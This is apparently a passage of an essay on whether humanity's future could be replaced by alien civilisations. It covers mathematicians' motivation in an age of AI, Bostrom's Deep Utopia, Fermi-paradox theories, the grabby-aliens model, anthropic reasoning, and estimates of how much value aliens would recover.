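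De Toffoli and Duede also consider the advice that mathematicians should just keep playing, as people do with chess and Go. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes the aim of a game from its purpose. The aim of Twister is to win, but that isn't why anyone plays it. They accept this about games but think that treating mathematics as a game concedes too much, because mathematics also involves building theories, asking new questions and teaching people.

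Mathematicians were saying that understanding was their real goal long before machines began taking over the problems, so they did not adopt it just because it had become convenient. William Thurston made the point in 1994, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium problems, says it wants a proof of Navier–Stokes because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. The profession's rewards do not match that goal, however. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan complains that universities have spent decades counting papers, so it is strange to blame machines for being good at producing them.

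Mathematicians disagree about the goal. Gowers, a Fields medallist, refused to sign because he thinks some mathematicians mainly want to understand and others to solve problems, and that neither temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026, belongs to the second group. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he told Quanta Magazine, in *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He warns that many people who love solving problems may not want to do mathematics if machines solve them all. In response, he has stopped taking graduate students and, like Lee Sedol, looked for work where he still seemed to be needed, moving much of his research to AI safety.

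The strongest evidence that people might give up comes from students. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a once-motivated student who no longer feels like trying because the models can do everything from a prompt. Another came to her office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked for what amounted to therapy. Many of her undergraduate researchers would once have applied for PhDs but now prefer to go straight into industry. She fears that when mathematicians are no longer heroes, children will have nobody to look up to. These are one professor's anecdotes, and students who doubt that a PhD will lead to a job may still think mathematics is worth understanding.

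Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried about the loss. He argues in Proofs and Prompts that understanding is partly a luxury, and that we don't mourn the skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. The analogy works well for people who only wanted to know their ship's position, but less well for those who wanted to know why the method worked.

These cases are better evidence about motivation than about value. A depressed person may lose interest in a friendship that is as valuable as ever, and a gambler may be thrilled by something that isn't worth doing. If a student stops working, that shows they were motivated by the prospect of being needed or being first, not that understanding has become worthless. The declaration doesn't prove that understanding is valuable either, since its signatories have devoted their lives to understanding. The cases do count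 against one version of the argument for pleasure, which assumes that people who can no longer be the best will be content to enjoy themselves. Lee Sedol and Tsimerman were not content with that, though both had unusual drive, and nobody yet knows what the students will do.

### Interpreting better minds

If machines keep producing results that humans don't understand, people may have plenty of work interpreting them. The declaration's signatories think AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics. Ted Chiang imagined a profession like this in *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (2000), a very short story written as an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, enhanced people called metahumans have left ordinary science so far behind that nobody has sent the journal any original research for 25 years. Human scientists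 now translate metahuman papers and take metahuman inventions apart to try to learn how they work.

The editorial defends this work because it still increases what humans know. Humans may also notice uses that metahumans miss, because metahumans don't share our concerns. For example, many humans would want a treatment that gradually made an ordinary adult as intelligent as a metahuman, but metahumans have little interest in one. So humans might still need to do research after more intelligent minds existed, if those minds were indifferent to us. Human research would be harder to defend alongside an aligned superintelligence, which would look for such uses itself and could explain its results as clearly as any human interpreter. Ranade expects companies to make benchmarks for clear explanations soon, after which AI will be good at explaining things clearly too.

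Even if more advanced intelligences exist, nobody else can understand something for you. A perfect teacher can shorten the work, but the student still has to see why the theorem is true. Infants work out that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and this is a great discovery for each of them, although billions of others made it first.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which effort is unnecessary in leisure as well as at work. If machines took over only our jobs, people could still spend their days exercising, learning and raising children. Bostrom asks what would happen at technological maturity, when a drug could keep you fit without exercise, changes to your brain could teach you a language overnight, and robots might be better at raising children.

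He thinks such lives could still be very good, and gives five reasons. People could feel enormous pleasure, which he warns readers not to dismiss just because it sounds shallow. The pleasure could come with rich experiences, such as appreciating beauty or truth. People could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they choose to hit the ball to the hole with a club, though they could carry it there. Finally, some purposes come from ties to other people and to traditions. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't do it for you.

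This is the most attractive form of the view that we can settle for comfort, because it leaves room for effort and friendship as well as pleasure. But artificial purposes won't satisfy everyone. Lee Sedol could have kept playing Go as a game with rules and a goal, but that wasn't enough for him. People in Bostrom's future could avoid this problem by changing what satisfies them, though some would see that as giving up on what they cared about.

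Other civilisations could also give people something real to do, because if older minds want something from us, we may have obligations that no machine can meet for us. *Deep Utopia* mentions the cosmic host only once, according to Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024).

The utopia he describes requires little of people, but it requires nearly every technology that physics allows, and probably a superintelligence to invent them. People who want perfect comfort therefore have a reason to build superintelligence, though those who would be happy with the comforts a rich country already offers have much less reason to take the risk.

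### Civilisations that turn inward

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) suggests that aliens may have failed to visit us because they "just get addicted to computer games", rather than because they blow themselves up. Evolution makes animals want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sweet food and attractive mates, rather than descendants themselves. Technology can provide the same pleasures without producing descendants, and it improves faster than resistance to it evolves. Pretending to colonise the galaxy is also much easier than colonising it. Miller calls this the Great Temptation, and he suspects that most intelligent species gradually die out because they devote more resources to their pleasures and fewer to their children.

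Razib adds that beings who can rewire themselves might change their goals until they have no wish to leave a virtual world. The futurist John Smart has a more hopeful theory, which he presented at a Royal Society conference in 2010 and returned to in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021). *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"* (Messerly, 2016) summarises his transcension hypothesis as the claim that a universal process of development leads all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space". They would make their computers ever smaller, denser and more efficient until they ended up in something like a black hole.

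The silence itself gives these theories little support. Suppose, before looking at the sky, you give a 60% chance that civilisations are rare, a 30% chance that they are common and expand visibly, and a 10% chance that they are common but all turn inward. Finding nothing rules out visible expansion. The chance that they turn inward rises only from 10% to 14%, while the chance that they are rare rises from 60% to 86%. Razib himself says the simplest explanation is that we are the first. Smart's theory predicts that planets with signs of life should be scarcer towards the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where more civilisations have had time to leave. This could distinguish his theory from the view that civilisations are rare, but testing it would require finding many planets with life.

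A larger problem is that a single expansionist group could be enough to make alien life visible, an objection critics also raised against Vinding's quiet aliens. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations whose expansion we could have seen by now, and each has a 1% chance of ever producing a group that wants to settle the stars and manages it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Even if the chance per civilisation is only 0.1%, the chance that none does is just 37%. So a strong tendency to turn inward isn't enough unless there are almost no exceptions, among civilisations and among the factions within them. Vinding's answer, that a majority could hold rebels in check, works less well here. The majority would have to keep watch over space for millions of years, which seems unlikely for a civilisation that has lost interest in the outside world.

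In his own essay, Miller expects some families to resist the temptation, because personality varies and is partly heritable. Their descendants would value self-control, hard work and children, and would inherit the Earth. He thinks similar aliens may already have inherited a few other planets. If so, those aliens would go on to settle the galaxy, so his theory explains the silence only if they are very rare or very recent. Smart avoids this difficulty by claiming the process is universal, but he then needs a reason why no group anywhere would prefer to spread out. The efficiency of computers is not such a reason, since a civilisation that loved computing could build more of them around other stars.

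Even if one of the theories is true, it would not be a reason to settle for comfort. If Miller is right, advanced species turned inward because they were addicted, and most of them died of it, so their example is a warning. If Smart is right, they may have chosen wisely, and the choices of wiser minds are some evidence about what is worth choosing. But his civilisations stay near one star to pursue ever more powerful thought, a highly ambitious goal that has little in common with settling for a pleasant life.

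## How common other civilisations are and how much space they would take

Whether humanity is replaceable depends on how common other civilisations are, and people draw opposite conclusions from the fact that we see none. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook finds an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe under one way of reasoning about our own existence, and less than a 0.1% chance under another, with the same astronomy and biology in both cases. Riché's estimate that others would recover 84% of the resources we left behind comes from this model.

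### How little we know about the origin of life

The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy today. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form in the galaxy; the fraction of stars with planets; the number of habitable planets in each such system; the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then technology we could detect; and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million.

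Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, nine factors determine the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, about 21% of the galaxies come out empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a minority of very crowded galaxies make up for the empty ones.

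The factors that determine how many civilisations exist are very uncertain, above all the chance that life begins. If the first living thing needed a particular large molecule to assemble by chance, the odds fall exponentially with the molecule's size, so even modest uncertainty about the size makes the odds enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues take one origin of life per habitable planet as their middle value, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their average for the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy is 27 million, but their median is 0.32. They estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking into account that we have found nobody.

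How much the silence adds depends on which part of it one counts.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

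Radio searches have covered so little that they hardly matter. The last row matters most, but it depends on civilisations usually spreading once they can, so anyone who doubts this should give it less weight.

A critic who reran the calculation found that the result depends mainly on how the chance of life beginning is modelled. If it is treated like the other factors, with every order of magnitude in the range of published guesses equally likely, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops from 38% to 0.004%, though the chance that we are alone in the galaxy stays at about half. The critic also thinks the method is biased towards an empty universe. A fraction can't be more than 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so nearly any new uncertainty makes emptiness more likely. Even learning that life might use a different genetic chemistry, which would give it another way to begin,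 could widen the range and so make life seem less likely.

The second complaint is a good one, since the figure of 50 orders of magnitude does not come from any measurement. But the critic's alternative, that life begins on at least 1% of habitable planets, assumes we know more than we do. It is based partly on how early life appeared on Earth. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve after life begins, only planets where life started early will have observers, however rare such planets are. Sandberg and colleagues also show that making life ten orders of magnitude easier to start would barely change their answer. Ruling out an empty universe would require some reason to think that the origin of life is not extremely improbable, and nobody has a tested account of how it happened.

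In a survey by the philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues, published in 2025, about 87% of the 521 astrobiologists who replied agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe. Fewer agreed that intelligent life does. The survey is weak evidence about replaceability, because the 87% would be right even if there were only one inhabited planet in every billion galaxies. The whole reachable universe would then contain about 20 such planets, perhaps most of them with only microbes.

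The Drake equation also leaves out civilisations that don't exist yet. Even if humans are alone today and die out tomorrow, a species that evolves a billion years from now could still settle many of the galaxies we would have taken.

### The argument from our early arrival

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) counts civilisations that appear later as well. Its model of "grabby" civilisations starts from the old idea that evolution from dead matter to a technological species takes n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that all n steps happen within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ, so doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six.

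The Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of steps. On the rare planets where every step succeeds in time, the steps are on average evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left over is about as long as the gaps between them. The Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years, so each gap should last about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps, while the 1.1 billion years or so that the Earth has left suggest 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

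With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs may shine for 20 trillion years. Nearly all civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, around small stars, so our early appearance needs explaining. By the paper's calculation, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

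The proposed answer is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline for everyone else. Soares relies on a looser version of this answer.

The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps comes from the Earth's history. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from treating today as a typical date for one to start. This works even if we never become one, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping. The third parameter, the speed of expansion, comes from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. A slow civilisation's territory would usually be visible long before it arrived, and would look much larger than the full moon. A civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so almost everyone it has not yet reached sees nothing. The model therefore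 implies that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these inputs, grabby civilisations already hold 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is well under 1% of the 20 billion we could reach if no other civilisation were expanding.

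Hanson and colleagues use the model to calculate how common quiet civilisations, which stay at home, must be relative to grabby ones, which expand, before we should expect to have had neighbours. There must be over ten thousand quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, and over ten million before we should expect one to be active here now. This assumes that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. They call such ratios depressing because they suggest that our own chances of expanding are poor. Anyone who thinks humanity has good prospects in space should therefore doubt that we will find neighbours in the Milky Way.

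### Doubts about hard steps and visible expansion

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues published one in *Science Advances*, arguing that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared when they did because the Earth's surface only recently became suitable for them, for example as oxygen built up. Some evolutionary breakthroughs seem to have happened only once, but that may be because the first species to make one kept others from doing the same, or because other species made it too but left no trace.

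If they are right, the Tⁿ rule fails. Civilisations would tend to appear a few billion years after their planets formed, once conditions allowed, and a planet that lasted for trillions of years would not be millions of times as likely to produce one. Humanity might then have appeared at about the usual time, so there would be no early arrival for grabby aliens to explain. That would remove the model's main argument that other civilisations exist, but it would not show that we are alone. Intelligence would follow from life more often than the hard-steps account implies, which would make it harder to explain why nobody has reached us, unless life itself rarely begins.

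The estimate of speed also assumes that we would notice a galaxy that somebody had taken over. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread inconspicuously, much like Vinding's quiet expansionists. On this view, the absence of civilisations that capture the light of whole galaxies suggests only that conspicuous expansion is rare. The paper recommends looking for alien artefacts and faint traces of technology as well as for missing starlight.

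Hanson and colleagues allow that alien civilisations might change their territory too subtly for us to have noticed. If we could still tell that we were not inside such a territory, the model's estimates of when and how often civilisations appear would still hold, but we would lose the evidence that they expand fast. Astronomers could then hope to find the edges of alien territory as enormous, faint arcs across the sky. The model fails altogether only if we might be inside such a territory without knowing it.

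### What our own existence is evidence for

None of these calculations settles whether our existence is itself evidence that civilisations are common. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a closed room if it lands heads, or a thousand people in a thousand identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who might have existed. A thousand times as many people would be in your position if the coin landed tails, so tails is a thousand times as likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who do exist. Somebody was certain to wake up in a room either way, so the odds are still even.

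Applied to planets instead of rooms, the self-indication assumption favours universes with more civilisations like ours. If two possible universes seemed equally likely at first, but one has a thousand times as many such civilisations, that one becomes a thousand times as likely as the other.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. The self-indication assumption always favours the theory with more observers, which seems to let a philosopher settle questions in physics without making any observations. Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on which observers you include in the comparison, and nobody has a convincing rule for choosing them. For example, we might be typical of young civilisations without being typical of all the beings who will ever live.

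### How the empty sky sets a ceiling

The self-indication assumption alone would favour life on every planet, but we see no sign of other civilisations, which rules that out. Together, the assumption and this observation give a surprisingly narrow estimate of how common civilisations are. Lukas Finnveden, whose 2019 simulation Cook builds on, illustrates this with three hypotheses about a universe of 10²² visible stars. Civilisations might arise once in every 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars.

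The first hypothesis implies that about a trillion civilisations have existed in the observable universe. Most would be older than ours, and at least one would almost certainly have come here by now, so we can reject it. The second implies about a hundred, few enough that all of them might have started too late or too far away to reach us. The third implies that we are almost certainly alone. Our observations of the sky fit the second and third about equally well, but the second implies ten billion times as many civilisations like ours, so the self-indication assumption makes it overwhelmingly more likely.

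The full calculation works the same way. Finnveden assumes that ships travel at 80% of the speed of light and estimates that an expanding civilisation could have reached the Milky Way by now from any of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets. Call this number M, and let f be the fraction of such planets that produce an expanding civilisation. The chance that none of them has reached us is about e^(−Mf), which is close to 1 while f is small and collapses once f is much larger than 1/M. The self-indication assumption multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by f. If every order of magnitude of f was equally likely to begin with, its final weight is proportional to

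f × e^(−Mf),

which is highest when f = 1/M. That is about one planet in 17 quadrillion, and Finnveden's simulation peaks at almost exactly that value. Civilisations are as common as they can be without our having met one.

This is why assumptions about biology have little effect on f. Someone who thinks life is a thousand times harder to start than Finnveden does will get nearly the same f, as long as they don't consider values near 1/M practically impossible.

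In this scenario, other civilisations would on average already hold 95% of the reachable universe by the time our ships arrived. Of the 5% we reached first, they would eventually have taken 64% if we had never come, and the rest would have stayed empty. When Finnveden varied the travel speed, the history of planet formation and the time civilisations take to evolve, the 64% figure ranged from about 49% to 81%.

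### A gloomier implication

The self-indication assumption also lowers our estimate of the chance that our own civilisation will expand across the universe. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2022) uses q for the probability that a civilisation like ours does so and v for the speed at which it expands. If civilisations seldom expand, or expand slowly, they leave more room for young ones like ours to appear. The assumption favours universes with many young civilisations, so it favours low values of both q and v. It divides the weight of each value of q by q. It divides the weight of each value of v by v³, because the volume a civilisation fills grows with the cube of its speed.

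Suppose you think the fastest practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Dividing by v³ gives weights of 1,000 and about 1.4, so you should be 99.9% sure of the slow speed. But if civilisations were slow and common, we would expect to see some of them approaching, so finding none would be evidence against the slow speed. If astronomers examined 30% of the sky well enough to detect any civilisations there and found none, the probability of the slow speed would fall to 73%. A complete search that found none would return it to 50%.

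Searching the sky for other civilisations doesn't change the estimate of q, the fraction of civilisations like ours that go on to expand. If you thought q was equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the self-indication assumption would make 10% five times as likely as 50%, and seeing no other civilisations wouldn't change that ratio. Olson and Ord find this troubling because one reason a civilisation might never expand is that it destroys itself, so every danger that all young civilisations face now looks worse.

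Universes in which few civilisations expand contain more young civilisations like ours, but this may matter less for decisions about the long-run future than it seems to, because each one has proportionally less chance of affecting other galaxies. The two effects cancel for someone who cares about the total value of the future and counts the choices of all our copies, so that person should plan with their original estimate of the fraction of civilisations that expand.

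### One model, several answers

Cook combined all of this in one model with eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the speed of expansion and the fraction of civilisations that expand. The table gives the chance that we are alone in the observable universe under three sets of starting assumptions, from most to least favourable to life.

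| Way of reasoning | Favourable to life | Balanced | Unfavourable to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Counting the choices of our copies, and caring about total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Self-sampling assumption, among young civilisations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Counting the choices of our copies, and caring about average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

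The rows about copies give the weight that a decision should place on the possibility that we are alone, which is different from an ordinary probability. Someone who believes that all our exact copies make the same choices we do should care most about the universes where those copies together have the most influence, even if those universes aren't especially likely.

The third row contradicts the grabby aliens paper, which Cook says implicitly relies on the self-sampling assumption. He attributes the difference to an inconsistency in what Hanson and colleagues compare us with. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing the Earth with other planets that last about as long, but conclude that we are early by comparing ourselves with civilisations on every kind of planet, including those that last for trillions of years. If they used the second comparison throughout, the fact that we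 live beside a fairly short-lived star would suggest either that there are few hard steps or that planets around red dwarfs are barren, and in either case we would not be very early. If they used the first throughout, there could be many hard steps, but we would still be roughly on time, because stars like the Sun will mostly stop forming within about 50 billion years.

The objection seems right, but the 85% is still uncertain. Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends heavily on whether advanced life can exist around red dwarfs. Their habitable planets orbit so close that one side may always face the star, and flares may sterilise the surface. If astronomers became certain that advanced life could survive there, our early arrival would be puzzling again, and Cook says we should then expect other civilisations after all. The first row would hardly change, because the number of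 planets like ours doesn't depend on whether red dwarfs can support life.

Other civilisations exist in both of the first two rows, but the universes differ greatly in how crowded they are. A typical universe under the self-indication assumption has about 7,000 grabby civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get only about 0.1% of the space it could ever affect. The universes that matter most to someone who counts copies and cares about total welfare are emptier. Cook's example has about 150 grabby civilisations, and ours would get nearly half of what it could have taken alone. Extremely crowded universes matter less on this view because, although they have more copies of us, each copy has too little at stake.

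### How much others would recover

In Finnveden's simulation, if we weren't there, other civilisations would use 64% of the resources we would have used, and 36% would go unused. Riché measured the areas under the curves in Cook's charts and estimated that others would use about 84%, leaving about 16% unused. Both estimates are averages over many possible universes, and decision theory bears on how to take those averages.

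Suppose, for example, that two worlds are equally likely. In the first, we are alone and would get 100 units of resources, all of which would go unused if we died out. In the second, there are ten copies of our civilisation in separate regions, and each would get 10 units. If one copy died out, other civilisations would take 9 of its units and 1 would go unused.

Someone who counts only their own effects has an expected 0.5 × 100 = 50 units at stake in the first world and 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the second. Others would recover none of the 50 and 4.5 of the 5, or about 8% of the total 55.

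Someone who counts all ten copies still has 50 units at stake in the first world and 0.5 × 10 × 10 = 50 in the second. Others would recover 45 of the units in the second world, which is 45% of the total of 100. With a hundred copies in the second world, they would recover 450 out of 550, or 82%.

The facts about each world are the same in all three calculations. The recovery rate rises because the person gives more weight to the world where others would take over. For a lone decision-maker, most of what is at stake is in the empty universe, where nobody would replace us.

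That is why Riché's Civ-Saturation Hypothesis mostly fails under purely causal reasoning. By his reading, others would recover at most about 1% on Finnveden's starting assumptions and at most about 50% on Cook's. The limits differ so much because Finnveden deliberately started by assuming that life is extraordinarily rare. A causal reasoner who found Cook's assumptions more plausible could still expect others to recover a substantial share.

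But causal decision theory leads to a low figure only for people who also reject the self-indication assumption. If a causal reasoner accepts that assumption, the probability of the second world rises to 10/11, because ten times as many people like them live there. They count only one copy, with 10 units at stake in the second world and 100 in the first. The expected stakes are therefore (10/11) × 10 = 9.1 in the second world, where others would recover 90%, and (1/11) × 100 = 9.1 in the first, where others would recover nothing. Recovery is again 45%, as it was for the person who counted all ten copies. Finnveden makes the general point that accepting the assumption and counting one copy recommends the same actions as rejecting it and counting every copy, for anyone who cares about total value.

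Accepting both at once would give 82% in the example, but that seems to count the copies twice, first to make the crowded world more probable and then to make it more important. Cook avoids this by not letting the number of copies raise a world's probability when he counts the copies' choices.

The 84% therefore depends less on a controversial decision theory than it first appears, and more on caring about the total. If others are likely to fight over territory and waste much of it, there is less to gain in a crowded universe, so the empty one counts for somewhat more. Others would also arrive later than we would, after some of the stars had burned out. Riché guesses that this delay loses about 6% of what they would recover, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

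### What would move the estimates

Another year of the silence that *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* describes would change estimates of how common civilisations are very little, because that silence is likely under every model here. Even in Cook's crowded universe of 7,000 grabby civilisations, the chance that light from one first reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million.

Seeing an expanding civilisation would change the estimates more than anything else. It would show that such civilisations exist, and Olson and Ord note that astronomers could work out its speed from the shape of its territory. With that speed and even a rough density of civilisations, the share of space that others would take could be calculated largely from geometry, and the dispute about copies and observers would matter much less. The one in 20 million figure covers only light that has yet to arrive,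 so if any signs are already visible, a better survey might find them sooner than that figure implies.

The most important discovery that scientists have a realistic chance of making this century would be life that began independently of ours, which could be on Mars or under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. The 38% chance that we are alone depends on the possibility that life almost never starts, and two separate origins around one star would practically rule that out. The critic's rerun gives an idea of the effect, since the 38% falls to 0.004% when life is treated as no more uncertain than the other factors. Biologists would first have to show that meteorites had not carried life from Earth to the other world, or from there to Earth. The discovery would also tell us less if the new life could not evolve into something complicated. Sandberg and colleagues think that many kinds of simple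 life might get stuck with a genetic system too limited for that.

The discovery would most change the estimates of people who reject the self-indication assumption and don't count copies, because those estimates depend on how hard it is for life to begin. Finnveden's estimate already uses the absence of visible civilisations to limit how common expanding ones can be. If microbes turned out to be everywhere, he would have to conclude that intelligence or expansion was correspondingly rare, and the share that others would recover would stay close to 64%.

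## Whether other civilisations would do as much good as ours

Even if other civilisations settled every galaxy we left behind, they might do less good there than we would, or even do harm. Riché guesses that they would produce 95% to 99% as much value as we would from the same resources, but this figure does not rest on any measurement, and his post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* calls it "speculative".

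### The case that we are typical

Riché starts from the mediocrity principle, the idea that you should treat your own case as typical until you learn something that sets it apart. Someone who has eaten one mango should expect other mangoes to be about as sweet. By this principle, anyone who thinks humanity would do much better or worse than other civilisations has to give a reason.

Most aliens will never settle another star, so he then narrows the comparison to those who shape a space-faring civilisation. He gives more weight to shapers whose descendants will get more resources. He defines a civilisation's shapers as the smallest group you could study and still predict the civilisation's effect on the universe 80% as well as by studying everyone. He thinks Earth's shapers might be ten people if control over AI is concentrated, or ten thousand if it isn't.

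Riché describes the shapers as the winners of a series of races, the first of which is between kinds of chemistry. The rate at which each kind produces civilisations is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, so two kinds will rarely have similar rates. Suppose carbon-based life in water produces a space-faring civilisation on one in 10²⁰ suitable planets, and its nearest rival on one in 10²⁸. If both have equally many suitable planets, there will be a hundred million carbon-and-water civilisations for every one of the other kind.

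The next competition is among planets. A planet much smaller than the Earth loses its atmosphere, while on a much larger one, thick air may block the light and strong gravity may rule out big animals. Among species, the winner is probably a social land animal that is unusually good at learning from others. Regions with large populations and easy trade then overtake isolated ones, states that value science and economic freedom outgrow the rest, and technology companies become rich enough to build AI. Finally, individuals compete for influence over the first superintelligences, and this competition favours clever people who seek power or status.

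Riché also expects evolution and economics to push intelligent species towards similar norms. Natural selection can favour helping relatives, reciprocating and protecting one's reputation. Any society that wants large shared projects has to discourage people from taking the benefits without contributing. Species that can't cooperate may destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons before they reach the stars, though he thinks this filter is much weaker than the races.

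He claims only that the winners would vary less than people assume, not that they would share our values. The early races are the most convincing part of this argument, but they have little to do with values. Wasps, octopuses and chimpanzees are all carbon-based and depend on water, but they don't seem to value the same things. The last race doesn't seem to narrow values much either, judging by Earth, the only planet where we can observe it. Riché's examples of people who may be shaping our future include Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would presumably disagree about what to do with a galaxy.

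Their disagreement does help his case in one way, because if human shapers differ that much, which humans win may matter more than whether the winners are human.

### What uncertainty does to the comparison

Riché also argues that we know too little about how a civilisation's ancestry affects its distant future to give much weight to any difference we notice now. Suppose we were sure that humans are kinder than typical shapers, and let p be the chance that founders' kindness still makes a difference after billions of years. Assume that our civilisation would then do twice as much good as others with the same resources, and that otherwise they would do equally well. On average, ours would do 1 + p times as much good as theirs. Riché's range of 95% to 99% corresponds to a p of about 1% to 5%.

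This result depends on the difference being at most a factor of two. If kind founders would make the future a hundred times better, our civilisation is worth 1 + 99p times as much as another. Others would then produce about half as much value as ours if p is 1%, and about 17% as much if p is 5%. So uncertainty makes civilisations nearly equal only if the possible differences between them are modest, or if we have no idea which of them would do better.

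The chance that founders matter could also be well above 5%, since Forethought thinks values may become locked in during the coming century. If our values could be locked in, so could those of an alien species.

### Wishes that depend on being human

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that we should prefer human settlement of space to settlement by anyone else. They think we should aim for what we would want after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and far more time to think. What we would want then probably depends partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain. Our descendants are therefore more likely than aliens to want it too, and they will have powerful technology to get what they want.

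Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a mind unlike ours would most likely care about things that leave us indifferent, rather than want the opposite of what we want, because there are so many possible things to want. A species obsessed with sorting pebbles could still do great harm through side effects, for example by creating billions of digital workers and ignoring their suffering.

A problem for their argument is that our descendants may not have human brains. They acknowledge that digital minds could change their goals quickly, because they would not have the constraints of a biological brain. Human ancestry may therefore matter least for digital minds, which are also the most likely to settle distant galaxies.

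If human settlement is better than alien settlement, pessimists about humanity have the most reason to change their minds about extinction. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −10 and alien settlement at −15, and thinks there is an even chance that aliens would come if we died out. For the pessimist, our survival is then worth −2.5 rather than −10, because it prevents a 50% chance of an outcome worth −15. Given the same chance, an optimist who values human settlement at 10 should lower the value of our survival to 7.5 if they value alien settlement at 5, or raise it to 12.5 if they value alien settlement at −5.

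Soares draws a sharper contrast between humans and aliens. He expects that a superintelligence carrying out what a random alien species would want on reflection would create a far less valuable future than one doing the same for humans. He would even prefer a future run by humans without superintelligence to the alien one, by orders of magnitude. He argues that what humans would value on reflection is complicated, so a species with a separate history is unlikely to want the same thing. But he also thinks the aliens' future would be much better than an empty universe, because evolution gives different species some of the same concerns and because cruel species are probably rare. He offers these views as low-confidence guesswork.

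Aliens might make up some of the difference by being better at alignment. Soares's wild guess is that only a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and he is pessimistic about our chances. Suppose an alien species' wishes are worth a tenth of ours, two thirds of species succeed at alignment, and misaligned AI is worth nothing. The expected value of an average alien species is then about 6.7% of the value of humanity succeeding at alignment. Someone who puts our chance of success below 6.7% should therefore expect more from the average alien species than from us, even though they value human wishes ten times as much.

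### Whether aliens would be conscious

If only conscious lives have value, a highly intelligent species that felt nothing could fill a galaxy with cities without adding anything good. Soares thinks such species may be common. He puts the probability that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at 25% to 33%. This estimate assumes that his account of consciousness contains no huge mistakes, and he thinks there is about a one in four chance that it does.

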